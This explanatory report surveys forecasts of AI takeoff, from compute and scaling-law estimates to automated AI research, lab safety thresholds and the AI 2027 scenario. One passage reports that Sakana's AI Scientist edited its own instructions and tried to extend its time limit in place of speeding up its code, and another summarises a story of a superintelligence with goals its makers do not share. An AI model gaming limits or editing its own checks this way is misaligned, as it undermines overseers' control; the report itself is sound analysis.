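Epoch AI combined its two methods into a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The older method divides computing power by an estimate of the brain's, here 10^15 operations a second, and gives only about 100,000 workers. Even that would be ten times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts at all the leading laboratories combined.

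A data centre does many people's work at once, which matters for a comparison made by Yudkowsky and Soares. They infer that AI could become far more efficient because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses only as much as a large light bulb. Epoch AI's 7 million workers would share about 480,000 chips of the H100 class. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling and supporting equipment, that is about 100 watts per worker, roughly what a human body uses. The interval is so wide that the true figure could be 2 watts or more than 1,000, so this estimate doesn't prove that AI has little room to become more efficient, but comparing a data centre with a single person doesn't prove that it has a lot.

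None of these workers can yet fully replace a person. Epoch AI's estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, and Chan and colleagues assume that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. If that assumption held, the AI's developer would have an automated workforce of millions almost at once. Most of the chips would already be running older models, so the jump would come from better software on the same machines. OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models in 2025, so using all of it for that purpose would only slightly more than double its capacity to run them.

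Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing power as a whole. Running costs are changing even faster. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Suppose the first expert-level AI researcher costs a thousand times as much to run as Chan and colleagues assume. Its developer could then afford the equivalent of 20,000 researchers instead of 20 million. If costs kept falling thirteenfold a year, the same budget would pay for 20 million in less than three years.

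## How did scaling change what people expected?

The overhang argument fitted badly with what happened after 2012, when neural networks kept improving as developers trained them with more computing power. By 2022 many people who expected powerful AI had come to think it would result from a larger training run, which a company could pay for, rather than from a new insight.

### Tenfold a year

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimated how much computation went into training well-known AI systems. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two gaming cards in 2012. AlphaGo Zero, five years later, used about 300,000 times as much computation. The amount used to train such systems had doubled roughly every two years between 1959 and 2012, and every 3.4 months since then, or about tenfold a year.

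Better chips account for little of this growth. Doubling every two years, they would have produced only about a sixfold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The hardware for the largest runs still cost only a few million dollars, while total world spending on hardware was about a trillion dollars a year, so there was room to spend more.

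Growth had less room to continue than those figures suggest, because it would soon have become unaffordable. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called it "astoundingly fast". If compute had kept growing tenfold a year, spending would have risen from $5 million to the full $1 trillion in about six years, even allowing for cheaper chips. The pace did slow, and Epoch AI has measured roughly fivefold growth a year since 2020.

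### What the money bought

OpenAI's study counted what went into training but not what came out. Two years later Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied the other half. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. They trained models of many sizes and found that if developers split the computing power C sensibly between model size and data, the loss L follows a power law:

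L = (C₀/C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. A thousand times the computing power cuts the loss by 29%, and a million times halves it. The exact shape of the network made little difference to the loss.

GPT-3 persuaded many people that an 11% improvement was worth ten times the money. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense language model, and found that its loss stayed close to the power law. The model had learned only to predict text, but given a few examples in its input, it could translate, unscramble words or do short sums without further training.

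GPT-3 was tested on LAMBADA, in which a model must predict the last word of a passage that people can guess only after reading the whole passage. Other researchers had noticed that doubling a model's size had recently raised the score by only 1.5 percentage points, and had concluded that making models much bigger was not the way forward. GPT-3 raised the best score from 68% to 76%, and to 86% when its input included worked examples.

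The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), explained why a small fall in loss can matter so much. A model first learns which letters and words are common, which removes most of its errors. The remaining errors are rare and hard to correct. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses, though any reader would notice the difference. Keeping track of who is dead, or where an argument is going, gains even less. The last small improvements in prediction therefore require something like reasoning.

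Gwern drew the strong scaling hypothesis from this. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks on more data, and the networks will develop more sophisticated behaviour because such behaviour helps them predict. Gwern said DeepMind held a weaker version, in which researchers would still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind. Gwern had once dismissed the strong version as numerology, but now credited Moravec with having been right about hardware.

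If the scaling hypothesis was true, the main secret was that scaling worked, and GPT-3 had revealed it. Gwern complained in October 2020 that nobody had yet built anything close to GPT-3, and blamed rivals' lack of conviction, since they had the money. Within two years, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and others had trained larger models.

*larger language models may disappoint you* accepted that the loss would keep falling, but predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. Gwern in effect replied in May 2022 that "the curves have not bent". Language models have since won Olympiad gold, so the sceptical forecast was wrong about what they could become. It was less clearly wrong about models trained only to predict text, because the models that won gold had also been trained in another way.

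### A better recipe

In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers had been training language models that were too large on too little text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model about 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly a model's parameters change during training, for runs of every length. This made shorter runs look less effective than they could have been.

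To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same computing budget as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task and took about a quarter as much computing to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other teams have since confirmed the rule of roughly equal growth, though the best ratio depends on the quality of the text.

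The correction also removed an apparent limit on performance. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their equations contradicted each other at around 10^24 operations, about three times what GPT-3 had used, because the training data would be growing too slowly. They suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point, give or take a factor of ten. In 2024, Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with about forty times 10^24 operations and fifty times as much text as GPT-3.

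So progress still depended on ideas as well as money. A better method gives the same result with less computing power, and researchers account for this by multiplying physical computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms. They call the product effective compute. If a new method needs half as many operations to reach a given loss, it increases effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips would.

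### From the price of a brain to the price of training one

If capability depends on computing power, a forecaster can try to estimate how much is enough and when somebody will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did this in a July 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. The report estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra kept Moravec's comparison with the brain but asked what it would cost to train a model that could do a brain's work.

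The anchors give very different estimates. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs 10^24 while growing up, which takes about 30 years, or a billion seconds. Repeating the work done by every nervous system in evolutionary history takes about 10^41 operations. Cotra placed neural networks of roughly brain size between these two and used scaling laws to estimate how much training they would need. The amount of computing depends on how long it takes to find out whether the model has done well. If each attempt lasts an hour instead of a second, the same number of attempts takes 3,600 times as much computing.

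Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then added forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to convert the number of operations required into dates. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the best-guess model gave a 46% chance that the necessary computing power would be affordable by 2050, and Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040.

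*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later assessment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that the report was right about scaling but that its date no longer looks plausible. The lowest anchor, the computation in a human upbringing, has already failed, since Google's PaLM exceeded the report's estimate in 2022, using 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and did not transform the world. As with Moravec's estimate, though, errors in the computation required matter less when training runs grow quickly. A thousandfold error moves the date by a little over four years if training runs grow fivefold a year, and by 17 years if they grow only about 49% a year, in line with falling chip prices. The forecast therefore depended as much on how long companies would keep raising their budgets as on the biological estimates.

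### Smooth curves and sudden skills

Scaling made a gradual takeoff look more likely. Developers could estimate the next model's loss before they trained it. Each step cost several times as much as the last, so they had to raise money, build data centres and sell the models they already had, much as Christiano's argument required. This made it harder to imagine a small team in a basement overtaking the world in a week. Although loss fell smoothly with scale, developers could still make large jumps between models. GPT-3, released only a year after GPT-2, was 117 times its size.

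The law also predicts loss, not abilities. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted what GPT-3 would be able to do, or who could say what a model trained with a thousand times the computing power would do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, but the 13-billion-parameter version scored much higher. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause, but PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance. If abilities can appear this way, a developer might train a model with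 a dangerous ability that earlier models showed no sign of.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and earns credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. When the researchers gave GPT-3 credit for partly correct answers, the jump disappeared. They also tested the models on many more sums and found that even the small ones got a few completely right.

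This explains the arithmetic results well, but not every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored a broad multiple-choice exam by the probability each model gave the correct answer, which can rise smoothly. Performance still stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain level, then began to climb. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that strict scoring might hide gradual progress, but doubted that this was the whole explanation.

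All-or-nothing scoring may be the relevant kind for takeoff, because a program with one wrong line often fails, and so does an experiment with one bad step. If a job has ten steps and an AI gets each right 80% of the time, it finishes about one job in nine. At 99%, it finishes nine in ten. Steady progress can therefore turn an unreliable AI into a useful one within a generation or two of models, although anyone who had measured its accuracy on individual steps would have expected the change.

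### The investment loop

Scaling also suggested a feedback loop that earlier writers had barely considered. Gwern described OpenAI as betting, like a start-up, that larger models would show impressive abilities, which would attract the money to build still larger ones. OpenAI had set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise investment on this scale.

The loop has worked, in that revenue has grown and spending has followed. The writer Benjamin Todd calculated in spring 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025. The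 plans listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) total as much as $740 billion for 2026.

Todd offers a simpler explanation than a runaway for why AI revenue was doubling ever faster. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Combined growth can speed up this way even when each company grows at a constant rate. If one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

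The loop can pay for itself only if a model that costs ten times as much to develop eventually brings in about ten times the revenue. Until then, investors have to cover the difference, and they can decide to stop. Chips are a limit too. Todd found that the price of renting them, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months, so each dollar of revenue bought less computing. And if the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.6-fold, as it did in the year to mid-2026, their share of the stock nearly doubles every year, which cannot continue for long. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, forecasts that the expansion will slow after 2030, when continuing it would cost trillions of dollars.

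### After pretraining

Until 2024 "scaling" mostly meant pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. That November The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scaling, said that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one Internet to learn from.

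This kind of disappointment was consistent with the power law, which had always predicted diminishing returns. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, doubling a model's size or its data lowers the loss by only a few percent. The question was whether another tenfold increase was still the best use of the money. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) inferred that OpenAI thought it was not, because GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which by the company's own index represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought an unusually large increase in training compute was one of the likelier causes, and took the model's roughly fivefold higher price as a sign that it was about five times larger. If so, scaling up pretraining could still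 bring substantial gains.

Meanwhile developers had found that they could also scale reinforcement learning and the time a model spent reasoning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model o1, released in September 2024. The model attempted problems with checkable answers, and training strengthened the reasoning that led to correct ones. OpenAI reported that scores rose both with more of this training and with more time to reason. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics Olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

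Progress then sped up while people were saying that scaling had hit a wall. The research organisation METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. *METR Time Horizons* finds that this length had been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but grew about tenfold a year for models released from 2024 onwards.

Some of that gain can happen only once. A laboratory that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute increases the compute spent on it fiftyfold without buying more chips, but after that it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Longer reasoning adds a cost every time someone uses the model, whereas a developer pays for training only once. It also reduces how many copies the same chips can run, to a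 tenth as many if the model reasons ten times as long.

Scaling has passed the first two tests more clearly than any earlier mechanism. The large training runs appeared, and they drove AI progress much as their advocates had expected. Scaling explains fast progress but does not by itself produce a runaway. The computing used in the largest runs grows fivefold each year. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and the remaining factor of about 3.4 comes mostly from companies paying for more chips. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, fivefold growth lowers the loss by about 8% a year. If budgets stopped rising, the loss would fall by only about 2% a year, and any further gain would have to come from better algorithms, which until recently only human researchers could develop.

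## How did automated AI research become the leading mechanism by 2024?

A laboratory with enough money can buy more chips, but it can't quickly find more good researchers. By 2023 language models could write working code, and some people expected their successors to take over the rest of a researcher's job. If AI research were automated in this way, a laboratory could add researchers by running more copies of a model.

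Earlier programs had helped with only narrow parts of machine-learning research. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that these programs had mostly searched for good settings or network designs within limits that people had set by hand. The new proposal covered the whole research process, from choosing a question to interpreting the answer.

### A laboratory instead of a program

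Good had imagined a machine that was already cleverer than everyone. In the newer version, many copies of a trained model, each about as capable as a human researcher, do the work of a laboratory. Like human staff today, the copies write training code, run experiments and prepare data. The model they train is a separate one that will replace them, so no copy has to understand or edit itself.

| | Seed AI | Automated AI research |
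|---|---|---|
| What changes | The program's own source code | The code, data and methods used to train the next model |
| Who does the work | One program | Thousands or millions of copies of a model, at first alongside people |
| How long a round takes | Perhaps seconds or hours | Minutes for a new tool, about three months for a new frontier model |
| What it costs | Little more than a computer | Data centres worth billions of dollars |
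| What has to exist first | A program that understands its own design | A model that can do a researcher's job |

The last row explains much of the idea's appeal. Models were visibly getting better at programming each year, while nobody knew how to give a program insight into its own design. Automated research could also begin gradually, with AI doing 1% of the work of building its successor, then 5%, then half.

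In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about a draft of his 2023 report, Davidson argues that AI research might also be easier to automate than most other work, because there is plenty of code to learn from and the work needs hardly any contact with the physical world. He adds that researchers know their own jobs better than anyone else's, and that they can use a new tool themselves without first satisfying regulators or customers.

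### Davidson's model

In 2020, Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) extended this forecast by modeling how AI could speed up its own development along the way.

Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include everything a person could do remotely and the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. Each task is weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably hand the task to AI within a year if they made this a priority, and that there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Davidson estimated that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about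 $100 trillion. The full *Takeoff speeds report* also counts a collection of systems as reaching 100% if together they can do all the tasks.

One input to the model is the distance between these two points, which Davidson measured in effective compute. His best guess was that training the 100% system would take 10,000 times as much as training the 20% system, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. The evidence for this estimate is thin. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a factor of about 100. GPT-3 had taken about 300 times as much training as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might need two improvements of that size, or a factor of roughly 100,000.

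The model then repeats the following steps.

1. It multiplies the efficiency of the algorithms, the computing power that a dollar buys and the money spent on the largest training run. The result is the effective compute in that run.
2. It converts this into the share of tasks that AI can do.
3. AI takes over those tasks in the wider economy and in software and hardware research, where the model assumes that automation is somewhat easier.
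4. More research produces better algorithms and chips, and a larger economy spends more on training. All three raise effective compute for the next round.

The model also assumes that once AI can do about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its value and begin to spend much faster.

In the third step, if AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). AI systems can also do far more of their own tasks than people did, which raises output further until the remaining human tasks limit it. With Davidson's best guess for how tightly the tasks depend on one another, unlimited AI labour could raise output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)³.

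| Share of tasks automated | Least increase in output | Greatest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end, when few tasks are left for people. The full model predicts less acceleration than this formula because it also treats computing power for experiments as an input that AI labour cannot replace.

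With rising human investment alone, crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes about 12 years in the model. When AI does a growing share of the research, it takes about five. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, and the median fell to 2.9 years. Part of this drop came from simulations with a smaller gap, and part from those in which AI research was much easier to automate than other work. Crossing the gap took less than ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12 years in another tenth.

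Davidson expected superintelligence within a year after AI matched professionals at everything, and a rough calculation quoted in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* shows why. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If doublings have become a hundred times harder by the time human-level AI arrives, the next one takes 4 million researcher-years. A developer that used a tenth of its training chips to run AI researchers might have 100 million of them. They would finish that work in about two weeks, and Davidson allowed them a month. The calculation assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without getting in one another's way.

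Davidson accepted Christiano's case that progress would be continuous, but thought there was about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year even without a sudden jump. He also found that, for a given difficulty of reaching full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives earlier. This is because AI that is useful in research but still far from full automation has to arrive sooner, and then helps for longer. In his model, lengthening takeoff by two years brought full automation forward by about three years.

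The median of three years is much less solid than the reasoning behind it. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* counts 16 main inputs and 50 lesser ones, many of them guesses, and reports that switching the online version to its "conservative" settings removes the explosion. The model also leaves out the supply of training data and any delay in putting AI to work. One of its guesses proved wrong almost at once. Davidson expected investors to start spending heavily on AI around 2034, but they did so in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT.

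### A hundred million researchers

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a series of essays published that June, brought the argument to a much larger audience. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that spring, expected AI to match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. He thought that what followed would be a faster version of the algorithmic progress already under way, with "no sci-fi" required.

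He estimated the number of automated researchers from prices. He supposed that by 2027 the industry would have tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, each renting for about a dollar an hour. At OpenAI's price for GPT-4 Turbo when he wrote, a dollar bought 33,000 tokens, so the chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips could match the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Setting half the chips aside for experiments left the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory. At Epoch AI's higher figure for the speed of human thought, the same chips would support only about 20 million, but his argument changes little because that is still far more than a few hundred.

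Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year (half an order of magnitude), which would make them 100,000 times as efficient after ten years. He expected automated researchers to achieve this gain, which he compared to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in a year or less. He thought AI could go from matching the best researchers to superintelligence in perhaps a year.

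He conceded four obstacles.

- Experiments need computing power, and the automated researchers would have no more of it than human ones. He thought this the most important limit.
- The last parts of the job might be hard to automate, leaving people as the bottleneck. He expected this to cost a couple of years.
- Algorithms might approach a limit. He agreed that a limit exists, but thought at least another decade's worth of progress was available.
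- Ideas become harder to find. He accepted this too, but thought that a millionfold increase in research effort would outweigh it for a long time.

Because of these obstacles, Aschenbrenner claimed that a million times as much research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, and he called even that estimate conservative. This requires each tenfold increase in effort to speed up progress by 47%, and the gains have to continue through six such increases while the chips available for experiments stay the same. If the gains stopped after the second increase, progress would be only about twice as fast.

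Aschenbrenner also passed on what he considered the best objection, from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet about a thousand people inside the laboratories produce most of the important algorithmic progress. Bradbury attributed this to academics' lack of computing power, in which case millions of automated researchers might not help much either. Aschenbrenner replied that academics often work on other problems, don't know what the laboratories have already learned, and cannot work at a hundred times human speed or read every paper in the field. Automated researchers could also avoid wasted experiments. He and colleagues he had asked thought most projects could save two thirds to nine tenths of their computing power if researchers made no careless mistakes and ran only the most informative tests.

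The academics lack both chips and inside knowledge, so it is impossible to tell from their record which shortage matters more. The savings Aschenbrenner describes are also estimates by people in the industry, and nobody had measured them.

### The first trials

Two projects in 2024 tested how much of a researcher's job AI could do. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, released the AI Scientist in August. Lu and colleagues gave the system a small working experiment, such as code that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare in minutes. The system proposed ideas, searched the literature and dropped those that seemed too close to existing work. For each remaining idea, it wrote code and ran up to five rounds of experiments, with up to four attempts to fix each failure. It then drafted a paper section by section and searched for references. Each paper cost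 less than $15 to produce, and the system could write hundreds in a week.

The quality of the papers was harder to establish. Lu and colleagues reported that some met the standard of a leading conference, but they used another AI system they had built to judge this. On 500 real submissions, this AI reviewer scored 65% on a measure that gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, where guessing scores 50%. Human reviewers in another study scored 66%. However, the AI reviewer accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. If ten papers in a hundred deserved acceptance, it would accept about six of them and 28 of the others, so its approval is weak evidence that a paper is good.

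Sakana AI also reported that the system edited its own instructions. When an experiment ran past its time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. Human reviewers later provided better evidence of quality by judging the output of an improved version. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature* that one fully AI-generated manuscript had scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, where standards are lower than at the conference itself.

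METR's RE-Bench, released in November 2024, compared AI agents with people on seven research-engineering problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics processor or predicting the best settings for a large training run from the results of smaller runs. METR had 61 human experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each, and gave the same problems to agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

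| Total time allowed | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours, spread over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts did, which gave them an early lead. But they gained much less than the experts from extra time, often because they kept adjusting an approach that was not working. The problems also suited the agents because each had a clear score and a small body of code. Real research projects last for months and often have no score. In 2024, AI could therefore do parts of the work quickly and cheaply but could not complete a long project, and automating the laboratory depended on how fast that would change.

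### Into company policy

Meanwhile, AI companies were planning both to use automated research and to guard against it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, which Aschenbrenner later joined, to build a roughly human-level automated researcher that would work on AI safety. That December, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI listed autonomous AI research among the dangers it would test for. A model would reach the highest risk level if, for example, it could by itself find and confirm a way to double computing efficiency. OpenAI said it would stop developing any model that remained at that level after safety measures.

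Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with two thresholds. The first was AI that could greatly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The second was AI that could automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The company thought this might allow "hyperbolic growth" in capabilities, which occurs when the growth exponent p is above 1.

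In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross it by either fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company or dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. An acceleration would count as dramatic if it produced two years of that growth in one year, or about a thousandfold increase.

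Each company described a much smaller acceleration than Aschenbrenner's ten years of progress in one, because a safeguard has to take effect before the event it guards against. The policies were also voluntary, and each company would decide whether its own models had crossed a line. They are still good evidence of how far the idea had spread, because three leading developers had written rules for recursive self-improvement, which few people outside a small circle had taken seriously a decade earlier.

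### Three loops

The focus on algorithms raised the question of whether better algorithms alone would be enough. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined the case in which automated researchers have only existing chips. Runaway progress under this constraint is called a software intelligence explosion, and whether it is possible depends on how quickly returns to research effort diminish. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) described this feedback loop alongside two others.

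| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI laboratories | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and equipment makers | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | All the work of building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

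The percentages are rough judgements that leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The estimate of how much effective compute could grow is even rougher. Human learning appears to be about 100,000 times as efficient as the training Forethought assumes the first expert-level AI will need. The remaining factor of 10 million for software is a guess at how far algorithms could surpass the brain.

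Forethought expects AI to take over these jobs in the order shown. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI laboratories can record how their own staff do it. Knowledge of chipmaking often passes from master to apprentice, which leaves less for a model to learn from, and production needs capable robots. But the slower loops are more likely to accelerate once they begin, because twice as many robots can build new robots twice as fast if they have the materials.

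The second loop closely resembles the one Solomonoff and Yudkowsky had described, and in the third, robots do the job Drexler had given to molecular assemblers. In Forethought's analysis, the older mechanisms therefore became later stages of the new one. If better algorithms failed to produce a runaway, progress might continue for years at roughly its early-2020s pace, then accelerate once AI could also design and build chips. That explosion would be more gradual and less concentrated. A software explosion would favour whoever owned the best algorithms and the most chips, probably in the United States, while the slower kind would also involve countries with large industries, such as China.

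### AI 2027

The best-known account of automated research is *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI agents to build the next, until the fourth, Agent-4, is a better researcher than any human. By the end of 2027 the company has a superintelligence that does not share its makers' goals.

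*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next with no increase in training compute, and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Algorithmic progress, compared with humans alone | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times as fast | 4 years |
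| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times | |

The superhuman coder is as good as the company's best programmer, works 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human researcher. It makes coding about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, because people still choose the experiments, which still take time to run.

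The second gap shows how AI progress speeds up further AI research. Closing it would take nineteen years of work at human speed, nine months at 25 times that speed, or four weeks at 250 times. Because the speed rises from 25 to 250 times during the work, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate about four months. On these estimates, the whole sequence fits well over a century of human research into nine months.

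Their estimates were far less certain than the story's specific dates suggest. Their 80% interval for the years of human work needed to close the second gap was 2.3 to 380, and for the third it was 2.4 to a million. Even if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100. They later added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

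AI Futures (2025), a new model from the same team, was published in December 2025, within months of the story. It predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

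## What did governments, scientific panels and expert surveys expect?

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, set up a panel on AI's long-term effects. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, nearly all of them established AI researchers. The panel did not include Vinge, Kurzweil or Yudkowsky.

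*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel considered Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. Members were sceptical of this and of any large-scale loss of control, but gave no probability. Some wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better and to work out how likely its different forms were. The group also suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, although this research had not yet been done.

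The report gives little reason for the scepticism beyond the slow pace of AI. Horvitz and Selman compared their meeting with one in 1975, when biologists had to respond quickly to a sudden new ability to modify genes, but AI had advanced gradually, and its own researchers called the pace somewhat disappointing. This slow pace was a good reason to think human-level AI was far off, but a much weaker reason to think that nothing dramatic would follow once it arrived.

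About five years later, the panel's other chair, Selman, said in *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had become more concerned, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Better perception suggested that capable AI might come sooner, but it gave little reason to think that AI would improve itself.

### Too remote for policy

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council. The report described the same mechanism as the AAAI panel. The committee agreed with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about runaway AI should have "little impact on current policy", but asked officials to watch for milestones that might show general AI was getting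 closer.

The committee also explained AI's great improvement since about 2010 as the result of large data sets, better learning algorithms and more powerful computers. These are the ingredients of scaling, but the committee did not ask what would happen if companies kept adding more of them. The computing power used in the largest training runs was already growing about tenfold a year.

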